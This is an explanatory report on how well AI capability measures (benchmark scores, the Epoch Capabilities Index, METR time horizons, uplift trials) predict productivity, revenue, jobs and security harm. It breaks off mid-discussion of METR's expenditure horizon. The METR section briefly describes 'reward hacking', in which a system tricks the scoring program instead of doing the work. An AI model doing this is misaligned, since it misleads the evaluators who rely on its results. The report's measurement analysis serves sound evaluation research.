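# Which Measures of AI Capability Best Predict Impact on Society

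## Capability, impact and the link between them

A measure of AI capability is a number for how well an AI system performs some kind of work. The most familiar is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Researchers also combine scores from many benchmarks into a capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They estimate a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They also have professionals compare a system's work with another professional's, and run trials in which some people have access to AI and others do not.

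Companies use benchmark scores to choose software, and forecasters extrapolate them to estimate when AI will change the economy. It is unclear how reliable the scores are for these purposes. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares two forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add roughly 0.9–1.6% to gross domestic product (GDP) in total over a decade, while Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, thinks AI could enable sustained growth of 10–20% a year. At Amodei's rates, an economy would reach 2.6 to 6.2 times its starting size in ten years. The paper attributes much of the uncertainty to a mismatch between benchmarks and economic tasks. Better-matched benchmarks would help, but a system that does an economic task well may still go unused.

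### What counts as impact

Impact here covers five outcomes. Productivity means output per hour of work, and is grouped here with total output. Revenue means mainly AI developers' sales, which indicate what customers will pay for. Employment covers jobs and hiring. Security harm means damage from attacks that AI carries out or makes easier, mainly break-ins to computer systems. The fifth outcome is faster AI research, which could drive the other four. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that some versions of automated AI research lead to runaway growth in capability.

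One of these outcomes can change without the others. A law firm that drafts contracts faster may produce more of them but earn no more and keep the same staff. A measure that predicts one outcome well may therefore predict another poorly.

The largest impact that forecasters discuss is that of "transformative AI", a term from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A later note, Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, stresses that this is a far larger change than people usually mean when they call a technology "transformative". Karnofsky meant the term to be broader than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine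 that can do any intellectual task a human can. AI could transform society through a few fields, such as scientific research, and remain worse than people at much else.

Karnofsky added a more detailed definition with three alternative conditions. The first is that AI can do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. The second is that AI can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing humans, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or over half its wages. The third is that an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of the transition. A system could meet the second condition before any employer used it, because that condition concerns only ability, whereas the short definition requires society to change. Two forecasters can therefore give different dates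 for "transformative AI" only because one is dating an ability and the other its effects.

### From a test score to an aggregate outcome

People often conflate several quantities that link an AI system's capability to its effect on society: the system's test score, its success on a real task, the uplift it gives a person (the gain in speed or results compared with working without it), its adoption, and the aggregate outcome across a profession or an economy. In contract drafting, for example, each of these can fail to track the one before it.

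The test score is the easiest measure to obtain. In 2025 the group LegalBenchmarks.ai gave 30 contract-drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house commercial lawyers. According to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), the lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, and the best lawyer did so 70% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 73.3%, which amounts to one more reliable draft than the best lawyer across the 30 tasks.

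Success on a real task is harder, because the necessary information is often spread across several sources. One of the thirty tasks required the drafter to combine a template, a term sheet and some emails, and to take the parties' details from a screenshot. Only a human lawyer included all of those details. Every AI draft had missing or wrong company information, which would make a contract unsafe to sign even if its clauses were good.

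Average scores can hide such failures. Suppose a contract must meet 20 requirements and a system meets each of them 95% of the time. Its average score is 95%, but if errors are independent, only 36% of its contracts meet all 20 (0.95^20). The share is higher if errors are concentrated in a few contracts. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) presents the testing firm Artificial Analysis's version of a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey. Its main result is an "all-pass rate", the share of 120 private legal tasks on which a system satisfies every criterion.

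Uplift depends on the person as well as the system. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to work with or without GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. One task was to draft a contract of at most two pages between a homeowner and a house painter. Access to GPT-4 raised the average grade from 3.00 to 3.24 on a four-point scale and cut the time by 32.1%. Students also wrote a client memo faster with GPT-4, but their grades did not improve. Where GPT-4 raised quality, the weakest students gained most. These effect sizes are now out of date. In a newer randomized trial, with Schwarcz again among the researchers, AI raised overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.

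The form of an AI's output also affects how much it helps the person using it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting of the text cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Testing the AI system by itself could not have shown this difference.

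Adoption also depends on things that drafting tests don't measure. beSpacific's *Benchmarking Humans and AI in Contract Drafting*, a summary of the LegalBenchmarks.ai study, reports that 35% of lawyers use legal AI tools and calls adoption "limited and fragmented". The researchers also asked 72 lawyers who already use AI what would make them use it more. LawNext reports that 35% of them put easier checking of the output first, 23% better handling of context, and 21% greater accuracy. Lawyers are responsible for whatever they send to a client, so they have to read the draft in any case. A system could therefore gain ten points on the drafting test without giving most of these lawyers much of what they most want.

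The gains shrink at the last step, when time saved on one task is measured against all of a profession's work. Suppose contract drafting takes up a tenth of lawyers' hours, 35% of lawyers use AI for it, and each saves 32.1% of the drafting time, as the Minnesota students did. The profession would then save about 1.1% of its hours. Whether that leads to more contracts, lower bills or shorter days depends on competition and on how firms charge. A firm that bills by the hour loses revenue unless it fills the saved time with other work.

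Official statistics may also miss part of AI's impact. The newsletter Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* quotes economists who tentatively estimate the US AI economy at about $250 billion in 2025, growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. They call this growth "largely invisible in conventional GDP statistics". The growth figure deserves caution because such a large adjustment depends on how one values a better answer from a cheaper model. Still, the gap in the statistics is real, because spending is a poor measure of use when prices collapse.

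Some analyses convert benchmark scores directly into economy-wide figures. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) weights a model's accuracy in each subject by the size of the matching part of the US economy. By this measure, a model with 59.2% accuracy on a benchmark of graduate-level questions "covers" $9.3 trillion of GDP, 31.9% of the total. The paper calls this an idealization because deployment also depends on existing tools, users' trust and regulation. The figure describes the subjects in which a model answers questions well and does not depend on whether anyone uses the model.

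### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator moves after the change it reflects. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduces OpenAI's benchmark of professional job tasks, classes adoption rates, usage patterns and AI's contribution to GDP growth as lagging indicators. It bases this on the history of electricity, airplanes and computers, which took years or decades to spread through the economy because rules, habits and procedures had to change too. It argues that tests of what AI systems can do provide evidence before adoption is widespread.

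OpenAI sells the systems being tested, so it has an interest in that argument, though the history supports it. Measures that give an early reading are further removed from real work. GDPval, for example, supplies the full written context for each task and excludes work that depends on conversation between colleagues.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, gives more weight to later evidence, such as observed productivity, than to benchmarks. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises an interview in which she describes benchmarks as "clean and contained" and calls observed productivity the ultimate real-world measure. She would like AI companies to disclose how many of their code changes were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI, and to run randomized trials on their own staff. She also notes that developers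 usually publish scores when they release a model, so public scores can lag behind the systems already in use inside the company, which weakens the case for benchmarks as early warning.

An uplift trial falls between test scores and employment data, because it measures people doing work but can take place before a tool spreads. Researchers have to compare early measures with later outcomes to find out which ones lead. A test score, for example, is a leading indicator of employment only if changes in employment later follow changes in the score.

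### Construct validity and predictive validity

AI researchers have borrowed the term "construct validity" from psychologists, who faced a similar problem with tests of intelligence and personality. It is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The "construct" is a quantity, such as mathematical skill, that nobody can measure directly. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives a simple check. If two mathematics benchmarks both measure mathematical skill, a system that does well on one should do well on the other, and the two sets of scores should agree more closely with each other than with scores on history trivia. If every benchmark agrees equally with every other, there is little evidence that the mathematics benchmarks measure mathematical skill in particular.

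Many benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The paper gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics exam that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A language model's score on it doesn't show how well the model handles large numbers.

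Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts an outcome that was not used to build the score. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a paper on translated benchmarks, cites medical research in which high scores on exam questions failed to predict performance on real clinical records. Bean and colleagues treat predictive validity as one ingredient of construct validity, but separating the two is helpful for questions of impact. A test could measure legal drafting skill accurately yet fail to forecast law-firm hiring, which also depends on billing and demand. A crude average of unrelated benchmarks could forecast AI companies' revenue well, but without a clear account of what it measures, nobody would know when to stop relying on it.

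### The shared-trend problem

AI scores have risen almost every year, and so have AI revenue, data-centre spending and many things unrelated to AI. Any two series that rise steadily will correlate strongly. The invented figures below compare an average benchmark score with bicycle sales in a town.

| Year | Benchmark score | Distance from its trend line | Bicycles sold | Distance from its trend line |
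|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | +1 | 101 | +1 |
| 2 | 27 | −3 | 104 | −1 |
| 3 | 42 | +2 | 108 | −2 |
| 4 | 52 | +2 | 117 | +2 |
| 5 | 57 | −3 | 121 | +1 |
| 6 | 71 | +1 | 124 | −1 |

The correlation between the benchmark score and bicycle sales is 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The correlation between the year and sales is slightly higher, at 0.99. The score's trend rises by 10 a year and the sales trend by 5, and the remaining columns give each year's distance from those trends. The correlation between the two sets of distances is exactly zero, so sales were no more likely to be above trend in years when the score was above its own. The score predicts sales only because both rose over time.

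The same hazard exists in real AI data. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026 and extracted the main dimension along which AI systems differed. Release date accounted for about half of the variation along it (an R² of 0.505, where 1 would mean all of it). Zhu then predicted scores on economic benchmarks, which are tests built to resemble paid work. Release timing and scale alone gave an R² of 0.459, and the average of the system's other scores gave 0.771. The other scores therefore contained a good deal of predictive information that the release date did not. But the outcome was another benchmark, so the result does not show whether the scores would add as much to predictions of revenue or employment.

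As Zhu notes, newer systems are better partly because of real progress, so adjusting for date to remove the trend takes out some true signal along with the coincidental correlation. If capability rose in a perfectly straight line and drove revenue up with it, no yearly comparison could separate its effect from that of time. A measure that predicts impact no better than the date does is therefore unproven, but it has not been shown to be wrong. One way to avoid this problem is to compare systems released in the same month, or occupations in the same year, since these share a date but differ in capability.

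The rest of this report applies three checks to every measure. The measure must predict an outcome outside the test, such as hours saved, sales or break-ins; agreement with another benchmark is not enough. It must improve on a prediction made from the date alone. The relation must also hold on data that were not used to find it, because with six yearly figures and twenty candidate measures, one or two will fit closely by luck. Even a relation that held for one generation of AI systems can fail for the next because of what Epoch AI calls "benchmaxxing", in which developers push up their scores on well-known benchmarks while the ability behind the scores lags.

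## Benchmark scores and combined capability indexes

Benchmark scores are easy to collect and go back further than most other measures of AI capability. But a single benchmark may stay informative for only a year or two, while employment and productivity take longer to change. Comparing scores with those outcomes therefore requires combining many benchmarks into one scale that covers a longer period, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does.

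### Why a single benchmark wears out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the benchmark saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score too high for it to separate them. Even a far more capable system could beat GPT-6 Astra's score by at most 2.4 points.

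The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems and is part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But errors cannot explain the whole rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best system of July 2025 had answered all of them correctly, its true score would have been about 47%, which still leaves a rise of 50 points.

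Faulty problems distort scores most near the top of the scale, because they make up a growing share of the problems that strong systems still fail. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A system has to change a project's code so that it passes a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 problems that AI systems often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*).

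The two faults make each other worse. A system that has memorised the accepted solution can pass a badly written test that rejects other working code. Memorisation can therefore raise a score without making the system more useful to a programmer.

Saturation is also common. Zhu cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues that found nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were saturated more often. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks that are too hard have a similar defect, since a bad system and a terrible one both score 0%. A benchmark is informative only while systems score somewhere in the middle.

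### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Epoch AI developed the method behind the ECI with funding and collaboration from Google DeepMind. The method links benchmarks of different difficulty through systems tested on more than one of them, so it can compare two systems even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

The first step is to collect scores as fractions between 0 and 1. The original analysis covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 systems. Epoch AI requires at least four scores for each system and leaves out ratings with no upper limit, such as those based on head-to-head votes.

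The second step is to assume a formula that connects the scores. Each system has one unknown number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two: a difficulty D, and a slope a, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The expected score is the logistic function of a(C − D):

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This gives an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks.

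| Capability C | Easier benchmark (D = 150, a = 0.2) | Harder benchmark (D = 165, a = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 12% | 2% |
| 150 | 50% | 10% |
| 160 | 88% | 32% |
| 170 | 98% | 68% |
| 180 | 99.8% | 90% |

Going from 150 to 160 adds 38 points on the easier benchmark, while going from 170 to 180 adds less than 2. The harder benchmark still separates the strongest systems. The systems in the middle of the table link the two scales.

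In the third step, a computer finds the values of C, D and a that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Suppose a new system scores 73% on the easier benchmark and 25% on the harder one. Solving the formula for C gives 155 from the easier benchmark and about 158 from the harder one. If D and a stay fixed, a C of about 156 minimises the squared errors on both tests. Epoch estimates the values for all systems and benchmarks together, so one new score can slightly change C for systems that nobody has retested.

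The formula also shows why a nearly saturated benchmark measures capability poorly. On the easier benchmark, a rise from 50% to 51% implies a gain of 0.2 points in C, while a rise from 98% to 99% implies a gain of 3.5 points. Near the top of the scale, one lucky answer on a 100-question test could look like several months of progress.

The last step is to choose a scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, and neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes two values by convention, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. The scale has no upper limit, and its zero has no special meaning.

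Epoch AI acknowledges several weaknesses in its index. A highly specialised system can get a low ECI despite excelling in its field. Developers may publish only their flattering scores, which Epoch tries to offset with its own tests and independent leaderboards. There is also some evidence that developers tune open-weight models, which anyone can download, harder for benchmarks than proprietary ones, so the index may understate the gap between them.

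### The trend before and after 2024

The table shows some of the systems that set a record on release, from the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026.

| System | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
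| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Small differences between systems' scores mean little. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored within 1.5 points of Claude Fable 5, well inside its interval. New data can also reverse two systems' ranking. An earlier Epoch AI table put Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of GPT-5.2, while the September table puts GPT-5.2 slightly ahead.

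Epoch AI found in two analyses that the best score has grown faster from 2024, though the size of the speed-up differed. The first looked for a break in the trend and put growth after April 2024 at 90% faster than before. The second, done later, fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to other models. The best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which is 2.3 times the rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

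Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that system an ECI of 167 at its release in September 2026. Globaia's dashboard, which draws on Epoch's index, shows a higher value of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Epoch had projected about 168 for that month, with a 90% interval of roughly 164 to 174, so 174 would be at the top of the expected range. The comparison is rough because Epoch keeps re-estimating the index. For example, the same dashboard shows GPT-4 at 122, four points below its value in the September table.

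The record ECI has risen so steadily that it is harder to test the index against events outside the laboratory. All thirteen reasoning models that set a record by June 2026 are within 2.2 points of Epoch's straight line, and the uncertainty in a single score is often that large. The record ECI therefore provides almost no information beyond the date, and only differences between systems released at about the same time can show whether the index provides any more.

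### Why one number describes so many tests

Scores on different subjects, such as mathematics and programming, tend to rise together, so a combined index can summarize them. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which measure how similarly two benchmarks rank systems (1 means exactly the same order). The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and only a little lower, 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories.

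Epoch warns that a wide spread of model release dates inflates correlations between benchmarks, because a model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, too few for a reliable correlation.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger collection of public scores, which covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks with 23.3% of the possible scores filled in. Two numbers per model capture most of the differences in scores. The first is general strength, which raises scores on all 133 benchmarks. The second shows whether a model does relatively better on long-context and coding tests or on competition mathematics and web research. It does not track general strength, since the old Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above GPT-5.5 on it.

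The paper reports that these two numbers explain over 90% of the variation. That figure comes from small blocks of complete data, such as 13 benchmarks for six models, and any data on only six models would be fairly easy to summarise in two dimensions. A prediction test gives better evidence. For each of 27 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the remaining scores using only five of the model's own scores and data from before its release. The median error was 4.83 percentage points, which is small enough to place a model roughly but too large to distinguish between models with similar scores.

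Two explanations fit these correlations. AI systems may have a general ability, so that whatever makes a system better at mathematics also makes it better at law. Or laboratories may be improving many separate abilities at once. They usually give each new model more computing power, more data and more training on every kind of task that customers want or leaderboards measure, so its scores would rise together even if the abilities had nothing in common. Training a model further on mathematics alone and testing whether its legal work improves could help to separate the two explanations.

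If the ability is general, a high index should also predict performance on work that no laboratory has trained for. If laboratories are improving separate abilities in parallel, the index predicts performance only on the kinds of work they have targeted, and other occupations could change little while the index keeps rising. The "leaning" that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found fits a mixture of the two, because it suggests that training choices affect scores even after accounting for general strength.

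### Do economic benchmarks measure something separate?

If one number can summarise a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, a benchmark built to resemble paid work may add no information. Zhu tested this with 12 benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard and 421 model configurations, each of which is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks were economic: GDPval, two tests of agents that serve simulated customers, and a test of command-line work. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the main tests used those.

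Zhu used factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus a part specific to that benchmark. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Release date explains about half of the variation along that factor. When Zhu removed the part of every score that release date could predict and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 points was just short of the 15-point threshold that Zhu had set in advance, and its 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7. It is therefore unclear from these data how much of the apparent general ability is a shared trend over time.

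The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Zhu kept a factor only if it explained more than random data of the same size would, and only one did. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks grouped together. But a broad knowledge test was more strongly linked to that group than two of the economic benchmarks were, so "economic" may be the wrong name for what they share.

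Zhu's prediction test, described earlier, also compared the two ways of summarising the other eleven benchmarks. The three factors explained 80.8% of the variation in economic scores, while the plain average explained 77.1%. Squared error fell by only 0.037 on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1, but the 95% interval for the reduction (0.019 to 0.055) excluded zero. A single average therefore misses some information about how systems perform on work-like tests.

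The advantage of the three factors over the average depends on the statistical method. The three factors predicted better with two kinds of linear regression, but with two methods based on decision trees, their errors were larger by 0.23 and 0.18. Tree methods need more than 96 cases to handle extra inputs well, and they predicted worse overall, so the linear result deserves more weight, although it is not robust.

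The gain averaged 0.048 on the eight non-economic benchmarks, so the factors helped at least as much with science questions and instruction-following as with the economic benchmarks. The eleven predictors for each economic benchmark also included the other three, which may have supplied much of the information. Zhu did not run the harder test of hiding all four at once.

These results are about predicting scores on other benchmarks. They can help in deciding whether to publish one average or several scores, but not in forecasting hours saved, sales or jobs.

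### Whether the units mean anything

A more basic objection to the ECI is that its units have no fixed meaning, because the spacing between systems comes from the curve that Epoch AI chose. Epoch calls the scale linear and says that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but on this view the data cannot establish that.

Capability could also be measured by a number, K, that doubles with every 5 ECI points. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a K of 1, GPT-5 has 16 and GPT-6 Astra about 169. The logistic formula then becomes 1 / (1 + (K_D/K)^b), where K_D is the benchmark's difficulty on the K scale and b is a rescaled slope. This version predicts exactly the same score as the original for every system on every benchmark. Progress since late 2024 has been a steady 14 points a year on the ECI, which is a sevenfold increase in K each year, and no benchmark result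 could show whether linear or exponential growth is the right description. Doubling K every 5 points is a plausible choice, since Epoch found at the ECI's launch that a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon.

The objection also applies to the 2024 speed-up. If someone stretched the lower part of the ECI scale, where the older systems are, progress before and after 2024 could be made to look equally fast. Each benchmark has its own slope, so the easy benchmarks could fit as well as before with gentler slopes. Only benchmarks that span the stretched and unstretched parts of the scale would fit worse. The evidence for a speed-up in the ECI therefore depends heavily on those benchmarks, and on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve.

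The choice of tests could also create part of the speed-up. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that public scores are concentrated in mathematics, coding, knowledge and tool use. Reasoning models are particularly strong in several of these areas. If benchmark designers moved towards such tests at the same time as laboratories moved towards reasoning models, the index would rise faster than one based on a more balanced set of tests.

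Defenders of the index can reply that changing its units doesn't change the order of systems, so findings about which system is better still hold. They can also cite some outside evidence for the speed-up. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in time horizons, dated to October 2024, which differs in size and date but points in the same direction. Epoch also claims less for its units than the word "linear" suggests, since it says that the absolute slope is meaningless, that only changes in slope are informative, and that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

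These answers work better for rankings of models than for estimates of how fast models are improving. Zhu built a related index that tracks the price of AI services, adjusted for quality. When Zhu removed the benchmarks suspected of contamination, meaning that their questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.998), but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6 in the annual rate.

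The best defence of using ECI to predict impact is that its units do not need a meaning of their own. An analyst can plot an outcome, such as the share of customer requests that each system resolves, against ECI and fit a curve without assuming its shape in advance. Ten points might bring a large gain in one part of the range and almost none in another. But the curve is reliable only over the range that existing systems cover. To forecast the outcome at an ECI of 200, the analyst has to assume how the curve continues beyond today's systems, and the choice of units can then change the forecast.

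## The length of task an AI system can complete

METR tried to give capability a meaningful unit by measuring it in human working time. It usually reports the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a system has a 50% chance of completing. A horizon of two hours is easier to picture than an ECI of 150, but it comes from a statistical model fitted to one set of tasks, most of them in software, so it may not show which work a system could take over.

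### How METR calculates a time horizon

The current version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. A program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.

METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. Usually about four people attempt each task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If two engineers take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time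 horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

Next, METR gives an AI system the same instructions, along with tools, and typically runs it on each task six to eight times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for "reward hacking", in which a system tricks the scoring program instead of doing the work.

The last step is to fit a success curve. For a task that takes a human t minutes, the formula is:

log-odds of success = α − β·log2(t)

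The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero when the chance of success is 50%. α reflects the system's ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, which is 2^(α/β) minutes. METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so each task in a family of sixteen similar tasks counts a quarter as much as a task that isn't similar to any other.

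Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and β is 0.6. The table applies the formula to five of METR's tasks.

| Task | Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds | 99.9% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 98% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 90% |
| Write a script that converts data between two formats | 56 minutes | 66% |
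| Make a program for testing share trades about 30 times faster | 8 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon follows from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39. Each halving of the task's length adds 0.6 to the log-odds, so reaching 80% takes about 2.3 halvings from the 50% horizon of 120 minutes, which gives about 24 minutes. This fivefold gap is typical. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, also found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons.

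For a success rate of 99%, the formula gives a horizon of 36 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because its data cannot support them. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. If even 2% of those tasks were broken, no system could reach 99% on them.

### What the hours mean

A time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take people, rather than how long the system can work unattended. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system with a two-hour horizon might therefore take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours. Running for three days without achieving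 anything would not lengthen an agent's horizon.

The work must also be hard to divide into separate tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem.

The 50% figure is also easy to misread, because it is an average across tasks of a given length and not the chance of success on each one. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Allowing three attempts per task would raise the rate of at least one success from 50% to 87.5% if the system had an even chance on every task, but only to 62.5% if it had an even chance on just the mixed third.

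Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in METR's whole dataset. In 83% of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with the about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. This helps users who can learn which tasks a system handles, because it will probably keep handling them, but the horizon alone does not identify those tasks.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

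Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models from 2019 to 2025 on an earlier set of 170 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizons of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and growth might have been faster in 2024.

The paper put more weight on that growth rate than on any one system's horizon. If every horizon were ten times too long, the trend would move by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years, but its slope would stay the same. The slope would change if the error differed between short and long tasks. Kwa's note credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks lack human timings. If METR has misjudged their length, the error would mainly affect recent systems and could make growth in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

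In January 2026, METR (2026) released estimates based on the larger set of tasks. Most were within the earlier margins of error, but growth since 2024 looked faster, with the horizon doubling every 89 days. The estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the system had not changed.

In March METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The software had penalised steep success curves, which made all the fitted curves too shallow. For strong systems, a shallower curve tends to reach 50% success at a longer task length, so the mistake had inflated their time horizons. The correction shortened the time horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

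The table shows rounded horizons from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, an article published after the correction.

| System | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure has a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. Its horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that nobody can tell whether the increase was real or due to chance.

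Alexander Barry examined the same result in a March 2026 note for METR. When he left out the tasks that METR had published, the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few research engineering tasks on which the system did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, so the high scores may be genuine.

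In another check, Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the system's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under the formula, a failure on a very easy task is strong evidence for a shallow curve. Without those failures, the curve became steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon almost doubled.

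Errors in the task lengths add to the uncertainty. Barry estimated that 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates, which lengthens the horizons of the best systems. He thought removing this noise might cut those horizons by about 30%, but he could not rule out no cut or one of 60%. Most of the changes he tried kept the results within METR's published intervals, and he considered the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of formula.

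In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The result is a lower bound, so nobody can use it to calculate how fast horizons grew in 2026.

METR has since tried two ways around this limit. One is the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which human and AI work produce the same improvement. Below that budget, AI produces more improvement for the same money. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, given up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about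 1.5% faster.

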